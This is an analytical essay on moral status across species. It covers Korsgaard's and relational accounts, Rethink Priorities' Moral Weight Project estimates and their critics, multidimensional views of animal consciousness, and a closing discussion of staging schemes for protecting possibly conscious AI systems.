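3. A being whose inclinations it is good to satisfy has fundamental value.
4. We can't claim this value for ourselves as sentient beings and deny it to other sentient beings.

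If the argument works, sentience is the property that gives a creature moral standing, and this holds for every rational agent, so the answer does not depend on who is judging.

Birch doubts the second step. He agrees that we can, and often do, value ourselves as sentient beings, but he denies that we have to. Korsgaard mentions food, comfort and freedom from pain as things we value because we are animals. But a strict Kantian could value them solely because a starving or terrified person can't reason well. Sex for enjoyment is harder to explain that way, but Birch notes that Kant saw no good in it, and he was presumably still capable of acting rationally.

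In a review of *Fellow Creatures*, Sebo (2019) is also somewhat sceptical that valuing anything commits us to valuing everyone, though he thinks people who accept the argument for humans should accept it for animals too. He refers to Sharon Street, a constructivist who denies that valuing as such commits us to any particular values. She thinks a person's reasons to act depend on the values she starts from. Two consistent people with different starting values could rank a frog differently, and neither would have to be wrong. So constructivism can avoid relativism only if some argument like Korsgaard's succeeds.

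### Status from relations

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reject the properties approach. They think an entity's moral status comes from its relation to us, not from its inner properties. One of their reasons is that we can't easily tell whether an animal or a machine has an inner life, or justify our choice of which inner property matters. They also think that people first treat someone as important and only afterwards "find" the properties that seem to justify it, and so derive an "is" from an "ought" they have already accepted.

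Suppose a child takes home one of two piglets from the same litter, names it and lets it sleep in the kitchen. The other stays on an industrial farm, where people treat it as raw material. If the piglets have similar minds, Kagan would give them the same status. On a relational view, the child's piglet might have a higher status.

A view can be both relational and graded. In *Alignment Is Not Enough*, Pasandi and Pasandi (2026) propose a four-tier framework for people's relationships with AI systems, with graded moral consideration. They base the framework on how people and systems interact, and don't claim that any current system is conscious.

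Vincent Müller, Kęstutis Mosakas and Anna Puzio have objected that the relational approach leads to relativism. They argue that without fixed criteria, judgments about moral standing may become subjective or inconsistent across contexts.

Relationships are, in Gunkel and Coeckelbergh's phrase, "objectively observable". Anyone can check that the piglet has a name and sleeps in the kitchen, which is easier than checking what it feels. A relational view can therefore pass the test, because if belonging to a household raises a pig's status, the child, the farmer and a foreign visitor should all give the same answer about the same pig. But this helps only with measurement. Whether sleeping in a kitchen should count is still a moral question, and Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" applies to relations as much as to capacities.

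They also reply that moral status becomes a "social fact". Coeckelbergh argues that language helps create moral status, because people repeatedly declare that something has it. Similarly, a banknote has value because people accept it, but nobody can change its value by a private decision. So even if a community creates moral status, its members can't each make up their own.

This answers the worry that any judgment is as good as any other, but moral status could still be relative to culture. Suppose that people in one country keep dogs as companions and people in another eat them. If a dog's status depends on the judge's own culture, travellers from the two countries could disagree about the same dog and both be right, so the view is relativist. If its status depends on the culture it lives in, both travellers have to judge it by local practice, so the view is not relativist in this sense.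 But then an abolitionist who visited a slave-owning society would be wrong to say that the slaves there had the same moral status as their owners, which is at least as hard to accept as relativism.

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh want to avoid such results. They hope their approach will help people challenge colonial and patriarchal power, and they draw on what Charles Ess calls "ethical pluralism", the idea that cultures share norms but interpret and apply them differently. The abolitionist could then appeal to a shared norm to condemn slavery. But if people can use the norm to condemn the relationships a society actually has, the norm's authority can't come from those relationships alone, so Gunkel and Coeckelbergh need to explain where else it comes from.

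Another critic, Henrik Skaug Sætra, thinks the relational approach is itself a properties approach, because how we relate to something depends on its properties. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh respond that they never meant to do without properties. They only want to change their role, so that what matters is how properties appear to us within a relationship.

They may be right about what comes first in practice. A driver who swerves to avoid a frog doesn't first consider whether frogs feel pain. But if she then sees that it was a rubber toy, she will conclude that she didn't need to swerve, and her reason will be a fact about the toy. Sven Nyholm, whom they quote, agrees that we don't usually work out someone's properties before we respond to them, but he thinks that mental properties still help to determine how we should treat them.

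### More important to whom?

In *Animal Selves and the Good*, Korsgaard argues that it makes almost no sense to say that humans are more important than other animals. She thinks value is "tethered", meaning that nothing can be important without being important to someone, or good without being good for someone. On this view, the human in the fire is more important to herself and her friends, and the frog's life is more important to the frog. In *Précis of Fellow Creatures*, Korsgaard (2022) concludes that there is no point of view from which we could plausibly rank them.

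Korsgaard believes in absolute value, which she takes to be value from everyone's point of view, so her position is not relativism. It can be absolutely good for a frog to get what is good for it, as long as everyone who can think about value has to agree. But she denies that a human can have more of this absolute importance than a frog.

Korsgaard, in *On the Value of People and Animals*, makes the same point with Kant's distinction between price and dignity. We can replace something that has a price with something of equal value, but a being with dignity has no equivalent. Kant thought only rational beings had dignity, but Korsgaard extends it to every sentient creature. Since dignity isn't a comparative value, no creature can have more of it than another.

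She allows one exception. Humans would be absolutely more important if their good mattered more even from the other animals' point of view. It is hard to imagine how that could be true unless the whole world, including frogs, existed for the sake of human good. Humans mattering more to God wouldn't be enough without a further argument that what matters to God matters absolutely.

Korsgaard can still explain why we would save the human from the fire. She suggests that things can be both better and worse for creatures with a more unified self, so the human may have more to lose. But she is wary of such comparisons. In a passage quoted in Thomas Nagel's 2019 review in The New York Review of Books, she says that even if a rabbit's life matters less to the rabbit than yours matters to you, it contains everything that can ever be good or bad for the rabbit, except perhaps the lives of her offspring.

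Her objection applies to summing welfare across creatures as well as to moral status. If a benefit to one creature and a benefit to another don't add up to something that is good for anyone, it makes no sense to ask how many frogs are worth one human, whatever status we give the frogs.

Saunders's review of *Fellow Creatures* presents this as a problem for Korsgaard's theory. Saunders thinks that our world is better than one containing only a single blob-fish. Korsgaard has to say that ours is better for us, the other is better for the blob-fish, and neither is better overall. Korsgaard accepts this, but the same principle has the harsher consequence that a world full of frogs in agony would be no worse than a world full of different frogs living contentedly.

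Sebo thinks Korsgaard could keep tethered value and still add up value across creatures. "Everything good is good to someone" might mean only that nothing would be good if nobody valued it. This claim about where value comes from doesn't imply that every good thing has to be good for some particular creature. Someone could accept it and still value the total amount of pleasure in the world.

A hierarchist can use Sebo's distinction to answer the question "more important to whom?" Saying that the human is more important than the frog can mean that anyone who has to choose between them has a stronger reason to help the human, even if she matters no more to herself than the frog does to itself. This is a claim about the reasons of moral agents, so the frog doesn't have to agree with it. Korsgaard can hardly insist on the frog's agreement, because only rational agents can follow her own argument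 that animals have moral standing. Agents who can follow that argument can at least ask how much the frog counts.

Korsgaard could respond that her argument starts from what is good for the frog, while a ranking doesn't start from any creature's good. She could also point out that the agents doing the ranking are human and have an interest in the result. That is a reason to distrust their answer, but it doesn't make the question meaningless. Suppose a rational visitor from another planet, with nothing to gain, has the only painkiller and finds a human and a frog in equal pain. Kagan's theory implies that the visitor has a stronger reason to give it to the human, and Singer's implies that the visitor doesn't. Both claims make sense, so Korsgaard needs more than the question "to whom?" to show that rankings don't make sense. The hierarchist still has to argue that the visitor's reason to help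 the human is stronger.

Nagel says one could also resist Korsgaard by giving up absolute value. Morality might then consist of rules that serve the common interest of a human community, together with whatever sympathy its members feel for animals. How much we owed a frog would depend on the strength of that sympathy. A survey might measure it, but the result could differ between communities. Korsgaard points out that, on this view, beings who had nothing to fear from us and felt no sympathy for us could enslave us without doing anything wrong.

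We might also favour humans out of solidarity, as we favour our own families, without believing that they are more important. The visitor from another planet wouldn't share this reason, and a rational frog would have an equally good reason to give the painkiller to the frog. So solidarity might justify giving it to the human, but it wouldn't show that humans have a higher moral status. Nagel adds that even if solidarity allowed us to put humans first in an emergency, it would not be nearly enough to justify routinely killing animals for the pleasure of eating them.

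## How observations of an animal become a number

In the example of the visitor from another planet, we stipulated that the human and the frog were in equal pain. A real rescuer would have to find out whether they were, and the frog can't report how much pain it feels. So even a unitarian needs some way to compare pain across species before she can apply the rule that equal pains count equally.

The most developed attempt to turn observations of animals into numbers is Rethink Priorities' Moral Weight Project. Bob Fischer, who wrote most of the project's reports and edited the later book, dates it from May 2021 to February 2023 in *New Open Access Book*. The project covered eleven farmed species. Chickens, for example, got 0.332, compared with 1 for a human.

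### Asking people or counting traits

In 2020 Rethink Priorities compared two methods. The "holistic" method is to ask people, preferably experts, which trade-offs they would accept, such as how many salmon we should let die to save a thousand turkeys. Kagan, for example, wouldn't give up a single day of his own life for an extra lifetime as a fly. Since a human life lasts more than 28,000 days, he concludes that a fly's life contains less than one ten-thousandth of the welfare in a person's.

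Surveys are a cheap and quick way to get numbers, but the numbers vary widely. In 2019 the blogger Scott Alexander asked 50 people to compare the value of human and animal lives. His median respondent equated one human with 500 chickens or 35 pigs. A commenter repeated the survey with 263 people and got 25 chickens or 5 pigs. Rethink Priorities then surveyed 490 people to explain the discrepancy, and found two natural ways to analyse the answers, one supporting Alexander's figures and the other the commenter's.

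Asking more people wouldn't help if their answers reflect irrelevant preferences. In another survey, people typically accepted killing rats and mice for medical research and pest control but objected to killing them for food, almost certainly because they disliked the idea of eating them. Someone might trade a year of her life for a year of a sparrow's because she has always wanted to fly. People also tend to prefer fur to scales, and four limbs to eight. Experts know more zoology, but Rethink Priorities doubts that their intuitions are much more reliable. Imagining life as a fly, as in Kagan's test, could also tell us at most how much welfare a fly can have, because having a low moral status presumably doesn't feel like anything.

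Researchers using the "atomistic" method score each species on a list of weighted proxies. They still rely on judgement, but they have to write each judgement down, so critics can find the ones they disagree with.

The atomistic method also has difficulties. Pigeons have beaten humans at recognising rotated symbols, a standard IQ test problem, but this hardly shows that pigeons are more intelligent. Titi monkeys are clever about keeping a mate and baboons are clever about dominance, so it may make no sense to ask which are cleverer. Rethink Priorities still expected the atomistic method to be more accurate, and the Moral Weight Project uses a version of it.

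### Four assumptions

The Moral Weight Project planned in 2020 to stay fairly neutral between moral theories, but gave that up to make the work manageable. Rethink Priorities' *An Introduction to the Moral Weight Project* lists four assumptions: utilitarianism, unitarianism, hedonism and valence symmetry.

Utilitarianism requires us to maximise expected welfare, so equal gains in welfare are interchangeable. If better housing for some number of hens adds as much welfare as an extra year of healthy human life, a utilitarian should be indifferent between the two, though someone who believes in rights might not be.

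Unitarians assign every species a moral status of 1, so any difference in the final figures must come from welfare. A hierarchist who assigned chickens a status of 0.3 could multiply it by their welfare figure of 0.332 to get about 0.1, as long as the status figure didn't count a difference already included in the welfare figure.

According to hedonism, only experiences that feel good or bad affect welfare. On this view, the ability to write a novel adds nothing to a human's welfare range unless it makes the best or worst feelings more intense. Rethink Priorities estimates that rejecting hedonism might reduce the animals' figures by about two-thirds, which would lower the pig's median from 0.515 to about 0.17.

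Valence symmetry means that a pleasure and a pain of equal intensity change welfare by the same amount. It doesn't affect the welfare ranges, since a range is only the distance between the best and the worst welfare an animal can have. But it matters when someone uses the ranges to compare charities, many of which measure their results in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). Averting one DALY means preventing the loss of one year of healthy human life.

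Suppose that a human's welfare runs from −50 to 50 and a hen's from −5 to 5, and that moving a hen out of a cage takes her from −2.5 to −1.25. These are the project's own illustrative numbers. The gain of 1.25, divided by the 50 units in a healthy human year, is 0.025 DALYs per hen per year. Now suppose that the hen's welfare runs from −9 to 1. Her welfare range is still 10, but the same improvement, a quarter of her negative range, is worth 2.25 units or 0.045 DALYs. (The project's introduction gets only 0.0125 in the first case, because it divides by the human's whole range of 100.)

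Given all four assumptions, an animal's moral weight is its capacity for welfare, which the project defines as its welfare range multiplied by its lifespan. Without them, a welfare range is only an estimate of how intensely an animal can feel, compared with a human. So a welfare range of 0.332 for chickens doesn't mean that three chickens are worth one person. An animal with a welfare range of 0.5 and a lifespan of 10 years has one-sixteenth the capacity for welfare of a human who lives to 80. That figure is rarely useful to donors, who usually want to know how much suffering a reform would prevent rather than how much welfare an animal could have over its life.

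### From experiments to a score

Nobody can directly measure how intense a feeling is, even in humans, who can at least describe it. The team therefore started from theories of what feelings are for. Feelings might represent how good or bad something is for an animal's survival, let the animal compare options such as food and safety on a single scale, or help it learn. On any of these theories, animals that represent, decide or learn in more complex ways might also have more intense feelings.

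Turning observations of an animal into a number is a large step. Richard Dawkins has suggested that simpler animals may need stronger pain signals because they learn less well from experience. *Welfare comparisons within and across species* also describes a problem it calls underdetermination. If two animals differ on some indicator of welfare, they may feel differently, or they may feel the same and show it differently, and the data fit both explanations.

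For Rethink Priorities' *The Welfare Range Table*, the team chose more than 90 traits with some connection to these theories. Specialists in birds, fish, insects and other animals then searched the literature for each trait in each species. If nobody had studied a trait in a species, they looked for research on its family and then its order, and used the result if it seemed likely to apply to the species. They gave each species one of five grades for each trait, from "likely no" (at most a 25% chance that the species has the trait) to "likely yes" (more than 75%). The middle grade, "unknown", was the default when they found no relevant research.

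Even this step involves judgement. Honey bees first got a "lean yes" for transitive inference, the ability to work out that A beats C after learning that A beats B and B beats C, while pigs got a "lean no". When the team looked again, it found that researchers had held pigs to a stricter standard. It applied the looser standard to both species and changed the pigs' grade to "lean yes", based on the same experiments. The team also had other people check 15% of the grades for each species. They changed a few "unknowns" to "lean yes" but never changed a yes to a no or a no to a yes.

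Duffy's *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* explains how the project turned grades into numbers. For each trait, a computer picks a random probability from the range for that grade, then uses that probability to decide at random whether the animal has the trait. A trait graded "unknown" always counts as absent. Traits that the team felt confident about count five times as much as the others. The computer adds up the points and divides by the human total, which assumes that humans have every trait. It repeats this 10,000 times for each species.

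An example with invented grades shows how much an animal's score depends on the weights and the formula. Suppose there are four traits, one of which counts five times as much as each of the others, and a human has all four and scores 8. In one run, an animal has the heavily weighted trait and one other, so it scores 6 out of 8, or 0.75. If all four traits counted equally, it would score 2 out of 4, or 0.5. One of the project's models also cubes the totals before dividing, which would turn 0.75 into about 0.42.

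The team couldn't tell which formula was right, so it gave eight models equal weight. It left out several others, including the Equality Model, because using it might have looked like an attempt to favour animals, and the Quantitative Model, because too much of the data was missing. It then added a ninth model, based only on the number of neurons, with the same weight as each of the others.

The project also adjusted for the speed of experience. The rate at which a flashing light starts to look steady, called the flicker threshold, is higher for some animals than for humans, so those animals might have more experience per second. Jason Schukraft estimated a 70% chance that morally relevant differences of this kind exist, and a 40% chance that the flicker threshold roughly tracks them. Multiplying these gives the 28% that Duffy used. If the adjustment is a simple expected value, it multiplies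 the range for an animal whose threshold is twice a human's by 0.72 × 1 + 0.28 × 2 = 1.28.

Finally, the computer multiplied each range by the probability that the animal is sentient at all. The team took that probability from estimates that three researchers had made in 2019, which it adjusted by comparing the animal's traits with the traits that humans sometimes display unconsciously. To keep the adjustment small, the team raised the ratio between the totals for the two sets of traits to the power of ¼. Duffy calls that exponent "somewhat arbitrary" and thinks ½ or ⅙ would be equally justified. If the result multiplies the starting estimate, a ratio of 2 raises a probability of 0.31 to 0.37 with an exponent of ¼, and to 0.44 with ½.

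The 2019 estimates also didn't cover every species, so some animals got the starting figure for a similar one. Pigs got the figure for cows, silkworms got the figure for earthworms, and carp and salmon got the figure for crabs.

The steps depend on observation to very different degrees:

| Step | What research can settle | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing traits | Whether a trait is measurable | What feelings are for, and which traits bear on their intensity |
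| Grading species | How animals behaved in experiments | How strict to be, and when results carry over from related species |
| Adding up traits | Nothing yet | The fivefold weighting, and what to do with unknowns |
| Combining models | Neuron counts | Which models to include, and how much weight each gets |
| Adjusting for speed | The flicker threshold | The 28% chance that it matters |
| Adjusting for sentience | Which relevant traits an animal has | The starting probability and the exponent |

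### The results

The table below gives the published figures for nine of the eleven species, with Duffy's median probability of sentience in the last column. For each species, 5% of the simulated values fall below the first figure and 5% above the third. The team gave shrimp the same starting probability as crabs because it hadn't studied shrimp sentience separately.

| Species | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Probability of sentience |
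|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 | 0.97 |
| Chickens | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 | 0.90 |
| Octopuses | 0.004 | 0.213 | 1.471 | 0.78 |
| Carp | 0 | 0.089 | 0.568 | 0.33 |
| Bees | 0 | 0.071 | 0.461 | 0.42 |
| Salmon | 0 | 0.056 | 0.513 | 0.33 |
| Shrimp | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 | 0.31 |
| Black soldier flies | 0 | 0.013 | 0.196 | 0.22 |
| Silkworms | 0 | 0.002 | 0.073 | 0.04 |

The medians are much less precise than they look. The intervals around them are so wide that a pig's welfare range could be anywhere from a two-hundredth of a human's to slightly larger than a human's. Duffy adds that the intervals cover only uncertainty within the method, not the possibility that the whole method is wrong.

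Much of the gap between chickens and carp comes from doubts about whether carp feel anything. The chicken's median is 3.7 times the carp's, but dividing each median by the probability of sentience gives roughly 0.37 for chickens and 0.27 for carp, a ratio of about 1.4. If carp were as likely to be sentient as chickens, their median would be about 0.25 instead of 0.089. The carp's probability of sentience started from an estimate for crabs.

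Rethink Priorities seems to trust its broad conclusions more than its table. Assuming hedonism and sentience, it gives a 70% chance that no vertebrate in the study has more than double the welfare range of another, and a 65% chance that the human welfare range is within a factor of ten of each of theirs. It suspects the low scores for fish are largely due to a lack of research.

Bees rank above salmon, which the team finds implausible. It kept the result because the two intervals overlap a great deal and it knew of no principled way to adjust the scores. That seems right, since correcting results that look odd would bring back the intuitions the method was supposed to replace. But leaving the scores unadjusted also means that a species can rank low because few people have studied it.

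### Present or absent

Rethink Priorities records only whether a species has a trait, though many of the traits come in degrees. A hen that looks after her chicks therefore gets as much credit for parental care as a human who raises a child. The team accepts that this is a limitation. Researchers could measure degrees of reversal learning, the ability to stop a response that used to earn a reward and switch to another, by counting how many trials an animal needs. But the team doesn't see how to quantify the difference between a hen's parental care and a human's without controversial assumptions that would probably favour humans.

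That is a good reason to be wary of inventing degrees, but counting a trait as fully present also assumes a degree, and a generous one. If an animal had each of its traits to only a fifth of the human level, and intensity were proportional to those levels, the simplest model would overstate its welfare range by a factor of five. Rethink Priorities admits that its results could change significantly if, for example, there were ten levels of reversal learning and shrimp reached only the second.

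Because unknown traits count as absent, new research on them could only raise an animal's score. But scientists find it easier to publish positive results, so some animals may lack traits that the team credited to them. Rethink Priorities thinks the shortage of negative findings might justify reducing its estimates by 25% to 50%, but not by 90%.

### Neuron counts

Pigs have about one two-hundredth as many neurons as humans, and shrimp about a millionth. If neuron counts were a good guide to how intensely animals can feel, nearly every median in the table would be far too high.

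Rethink Priorities doubts that neuron counts are a good proxy for moral weight. Larger animals need extra neurons to control bigger muscles and process more sensory information, and a total doesn't show how the neurons are organised or used. Rethink Priorities still gave neuron counts one-ninth of the weight in its estimates, partly to reflect what other people believed, and describes this as "a kind of compromise with community credences".

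Including neuron counts hardly changed the medians. The pig's median fell from 0.565 to 0.512 in Duffy's figures, which differ slightly from the published ones. But its 5th percentile fell from 0.199 to 0.005, so the lower end of its interval is near zero almost entirely because of the neuron-count model.

Fischer argues that even a much greater emphasis on neurons wouldn't change much. He points out that giving a 20% chance to the hypothesis that animals have a welfare range of zero wouldn't cut the estimates tenfold. This is true of the mean. Neuron counts would need about four-fifths of the weight to reduce the pig's mean estimate to a fifth of what it would be without them. But the pig's median would drop to about 0.005, a hundredth of the published figure, once neuron counts had more than half the weight. So someone who thinks neuron counts are probably the right measure should reject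 the table, while someone who gives them a modest chance can keep it more or less as it is.

### Four critical junctures

A critic who runs a human welfare organisation collected these complaints in *Is RP's Moral Weights Project too animal friendly?* He argues that the project took the animal-friendly option at four points, and estimates how much three of them raised the results:

- It relied on researchers who were sympathetic to animals or at best neutral (no estimate).
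- It assumed hedonism (1.5 to 10 times).
- It gave little weight to neuron counts (1.5 to 5 times).
- It applied no discount when an animal showed the same behaviour as a human (2 to 10 times).

Different choices could therefore have lowered the medians by a factor of 5 to 500. He doesn't claim any of the decisions was wrong, and he admits his own human-centred bias.

The figure of 500 comes from multiplying the three highest estimates, which is reasonable only if they are independent. He concedes in a footnote that a heavier weight for neuron counts might already make up for the missing discount on behaviour. If so, we should use only the larger of those two, and the most extreme figure falls to 100. He also guessed the range for behaviour, because the project had published nothing he could base it on.

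In reply, Fischer lists three choices that went against animals: the project gave no credit for abilities that humans lack, such as sensing magnetic fields, treated unknown traits as absent, and gave considerable weight to some neurophysiological traits that, in the team's view, imply implausibly large differences between species. The critic doubts that any of these changed the results by more than a factor of two. The published intervals for pigs, octopuses and shrimp all have upper ends above 1, so they contradict Fischer's other claim, that taking humans as the standard prevented any animal from having a larger welfare range than ours. Both the flicker adjustment and a model that divides an animal's emotional traits by its cognitive ones can push a range past the human level.

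Fischer mainly argues that the decisions should be judged by whether they were wrong, not by whom they favoured. If neuron counts deserve more weight, someone should explain why and how much. He is right that a choice can favour animals and still be correct. But the direction of the choices would matter less if someone could test the results. Rethink Priorities concedes that it has no independent way to check whether a welfare range is accurate, so a consistent bias in the judgements could go unnoticed. Fischer, who has worked on animal issues for years, acknowledges that he isn't above motivated reasoning. The critic's suggestion of adding one or two sceptical researchers to the team seems sensible even if every decision was defensible.

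Critics also object to the results themselves, which many people find too high to believe. Rethink Priorities' *Don't Balk at Animal-friendly Results* replies that if hedonism is true, it wouldn't be surprising for humans and animals to have equal welfare ranges. Humans may have a greater variety of feelings than pigs, but for a hedonist the intensity of feelings probably matters, not their variety. This argument is meant to stop people from rejecting the figures out of hand, not to show that the ranges are equal.

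### A shortcut

The critic also noticed that most of the models weight the same traits in different ways. He suggests that a simple formula comes close to the published medians:

share of behavioural proxies × probability of sentience = median welfare range

For pigs, the probability of sentience is 0.973 and the median is 0.515. If the formula is right, pigs have about 53% of the behavioural proxies, since 0.53 × 0.973 is about 0.515. We calculated that share from the median, so it doesn't confirm the formula. To test the formula, we would have to count the pig's grades separately. In the simulation, a "likely yes" is worth 0.875 on average, so if we ignore the fivefold weighting, pigs would reach 53% with a "likely yes" on about 60% of the traits and "unknown" on the rest.

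The same calculation for carp gives a share of 27%. If the formula is roughly right, the pig's median is almost six times the carp's because researchers have credited pigs with about twice as many traits as carp and consider them about three times as likely to be sentient. The complicated simulation would then mainly affect the width of the intervals.

### What the book changed

Fischer's book *Weighing Animal Welfare* came out in 2024, and its website describes the results as "tentative, proof-of-concept". Fischer says the basic method is the same, with better explanations and more attention to its limits. He summarizes the main finding without numbers, saying that many farmed animals can probably have pains not much less intense than the worst human ones. He also stresses that the estimates are moral weights only if certain controversial assumptions hold.

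The calculation did change, though. A commenter on *Is RP's Moral Weights Project too animal friendly?* quotes the book as giving 60% of the weight to a model that adds up traits, 30% to one based on neurophysiology and 10% to the Equality Model, which the project had earlier left out. If the Equality Model gives every sentient animal the same range as a human, it adds 0.1 to an animal's average range before the adjustment for sentience, however few traits the animal has. For a black soldier fly with a one-in-five chance of being sentient, that becomes 0.02 after the adjustment, more than the fly's median in the earlier table.

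Readers who compared the two sets of estimates found that the figures for small animals and fish had risen most. Black soldier flies went from 0.013 to 0.073 and carp from 0.089 to 0.24, while chickens rose only from 0.332 to 0.40 and pigs fell from 0.515 to 0.44. The new figures are means and the old ones medians, which exaggerates some of the changes; according to Duffy, the earlier mean for carp was already about 0.18.

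The commenter objects that the weights are close to arbitrary. The book apparently gives them in a single line, and people who don't know how to weight three models tend to give each a substantial share, even if one is badly wrong. He compares this to asking seven-year-olds how gravity weakens with distance and averaging their answers. The comparison is a little unfair, because physicists can test the law of gravity, while nobody can yet test an estimate of a carp's welfare range.

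## How precise the order and the ratios are

The Moral Weight Project's two sets of estimates put four farmed animals in the same order: pigs, chickens, carp and black soldier flies. The gaps between the animals differ, however. The pig's figure was about 40 times the fly's in the earlier set and only about 6 times in the book, though part of that change comes from comparing medians with means.

The order may therefore be more reliable than the ratios. But the same team produced both sets by much the same method, so their agreement is a weak test. A stronger test is to combine the evidence differently and see which animals change rank.

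### Five dimensions instead of one scale

Doctors grade patients with disorders of consciousness by level, with coma at the bottom and wakefulness at the top. Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020), in *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, argue that it would be a mistake to put animals on a scale like that. They think it "barely makes sense" to ask whether a human is more conscious than an octopus, because any single scale would leave out important differences. They propose five dimensions instead:

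- Perceptual richness is how much detail an animal consciously perceives through a given sense. Elephants probably have richer experiences of smell than humans do, and less detailed visual ones.
- Evaluative richness is how finely an animal's good and bad feelings respond to its situation. Rats will put up with a colder chamber to reach a sweeter drink, which suggests that they weigh the two against each other.
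- Unity is how far an animal's experiences at one time belong to a single point of view. In much of a pigeon's visual field, what it learns with one eye usually doesn't carry over to the other.
- Temporality is how far experience connects the present with the past and the future. California scrub-jays plan ahead when they store food.
- Selfhood is awareness of oneself as distinct from the world. Chimpanzees, dolphins, elephants and magpies have reportedly recognised a mark on their own bodies in a mirror, and so has a small fish, the cleaner wrasse, although that result is controversial.

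Each species then has a profile instead of a level. Nobody can yet put numbers on all five dimensions, and Birch and colleagues' profiles of elephants, crows and their relatives, and octopuses and their relatives are conjectures. Birch and colleagues do make rough comparisons on single dimensions. For example, mammals may have more unified experiences than birds, because mammals have a thick band of fibres joining the two halves of the brain and birds don't. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems*, a review of the biology of suffering, uses the five dimensions to organise findings but doesn't claim they are a validated scale.

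The dimensions themselves have parts. The richness of an animal's vision depends on how much the animal sees at once, how small a difference it can notice, and how well it sorts what it sees into categories. Birch and colleagues say that a species ahead on all three has richer visual experiences overall. If species ahead on one part are often behind on another, they would compare species on each part separately.

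The same rule ought to work for the dimensions. If one species ranked higher than another on every dimension, it would be odd to insist that neither was more conscious. So having several dimensions doesn't rule out an order, but it leaves some pairs unranked, and humans and octopuses may be one of them.

### What survives a change of weights

In an example with invented numbers, researchers score three animals from 0 to 10 for planning and for evaluative richness, and we combine the scores in two ways.

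| Animal | Planning | Evaluative richness | Equal weights | 0.7 for planning, 0.3 for evaluative richness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| B | 5 | 7 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 3.0 | 3.4 |

B comes first with equal weights. A and B tie when planning gets 4/7 of the weight (about 0.57), and A comes first when planning gets more than that. C is last under any positive weights, because A and B both score higher than C on both capacities.

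We don't need exact weights to rank A and B either. If everyone agreed that planning deserves between 0.6 and 0.9 of the weight, A would rank ahead of B throughout that range. Anyone who puts B first has to argue that planning deserves less than 0.57.

C's position is also safer because it depends only on which animal scored higher on each test. Ranking A against B also requires knowing how much higher, and how to trade one capacity for the other. Suppose the planning test gives only an order, so that scores of 6, 5 and 4 would describe the three animals just as well as 8, 5 and 4. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, A would drop to 5.1 and fall below B, which would stay at 5.6. C would remain last under any spacing that kept the same order.

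Even so, C is last only on this list of capacities. If we add a third capacity, smell, on which A and B score 2 and C scores 9, the totals become 13, 14 and 15, so C comes first with equal weights. The same worry applies to the Moral Weight Project, which gave animals no credit for abilities that humans lack. If humans write the list, an animal may look inferior on every listed capacity because the list omits what it does best.

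Adding capacities to the list also makes it rarer for one animal to rank clearly above another. If a coin toss decided which of two animals scored higher on each capacity, one of them would be ahead on every capacity half the time with a list of two, but only one time in sixteen with a list of five. Real capacities probably aren't that independent. Birch and colleagues suggest, for instance, that temporality and selfhood may go together. If they do, more pairs of species would have a clear order than the coin tosses imply.

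I said "positive weights", and for some dimensions even that is open to question.

Birch and colleagues raise the possibility that every bird is two closely cooperating subjects, one for each half of its brain, and that an octopus is as many as nine. The evidence is inconclusive, but if a bird in pain were two sufferers, low unity would be a reason to give its pain more weight.

One way to set the weights is to ask the public. The two online studies in *Dimensions of Moral Status* tested which of the five dimensions affect people's moral concern for other beings. Signs of rich and complex visual processing had strong effects, stronger than signs of self-awareness. DeGrazia and Millum, who tie the strength of an individual's rights to self-awareness, would presumably give self-awareness more weight. The studies can show that most people disagree with them, but not which weighting is correct.

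### Two rules for the same evidence

The choice of a rule can matter as much as the choice of weights. Mikeda (2026), in *When Should We Protect AI*, proposes a scheme for deciding what developers owe to AI systems that might be conscious. It also has five dimensions, though not the same five:

- phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is something it is like to be the system
- affective valence, the capacity for good and bad feelings
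- metacognition, or awareness of its own processing
- self-narrative, a sense of itself as continuing over time
- agency, the pursuit of goals

Evidence on each dimension can reach Threshold 1, 2 or 3. Mikeda offers two rules for turning the results on the five dimensions into a stage from 1 to 4. One rule is nested, with each stage building on the one below, and the other is based on a count.

| Stage | Nested rule | Counting rule |
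|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phenomenal consciousness at Threshold 1 | One or two dimensions at Threshold 1 |
| 2 | Metacognition at Threshold 1 as well | Three dimensions at Threshold 1, or one at Threshold 2 |
| 3 | Self-narrative and agency at Threshold 1 as well, with at least one of the four at Threshold 2 | Two dimensions at Threshold 2 |
| 4 | Several dimensions at Threshold 2, with strong evidence that converges | Three dimensions at Threshold 2, or any at Threshold 3 |

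Suppose system X has Threshold 3 evidence of agency and no evidence of anything else. The counting rule puts it at Stage 4, where Mikeda recommends full precautionary treatment and considering legal protection. Under the nested rule it doesn't reach Stage 1, because nothing suggests that it is conscious. System Y, which has Threshold 1 evidence of phenomenal consciousness and metacognition, is at Stage 1 under the counting rule and Stage 2 under the nested rule. So with the same evidence, X ranks above Y under the counting rule and below Y under the nested rule.

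The dispute between the rules is partly the dispute about HAL. Kagan thinks we could wrong a computer with goals even if it felt nothing, and he could accept a rule that lets agency count alone, but Brouwer and van der Deijl could not. Mikeda sometimes seems to agree with Brouwer and van der Deijl, since she also says that the other dimensions become morally relevant only once the evidence for phenomenal consciousness reaches Threshold 2. This is hard to reconcile with a counting rule under which agency alone can be enough for the highest stage.

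Mikeda regards the rules as complementary. The nested rule is for systems whose architecture people can inspect, and the counting rule is for black boxes. Strangely, X could then fall from Stage 4 to no stage at all because its developer published how it works. Part of that fall would come from switching rules, and would happen even if the published details told us nothing new about X's agency or consciousness. So a defender couldn't explain the whole fall by saying that the stages track our evidence and our evidence has changed.

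One of Mikeda's own examples is OpenClaw, an open-source agent that carries out tasks on a user's computer and remembers earlier sessions. She finds Threshold 1 evidence of metacognition and self-narrative, and evidence of agency approaching Threshold 2, but places it no higher than Stage 1 under either rule. If its agency is near Threshold 2, though, it has presumably passed Threshold 1 on all three dimensions, which would put it at Stage 2 under the counting rule as worded. The difference matters in practice because Stage 2 adds welfare monitoring and ethical review to the documentation that Stage 1 requires.

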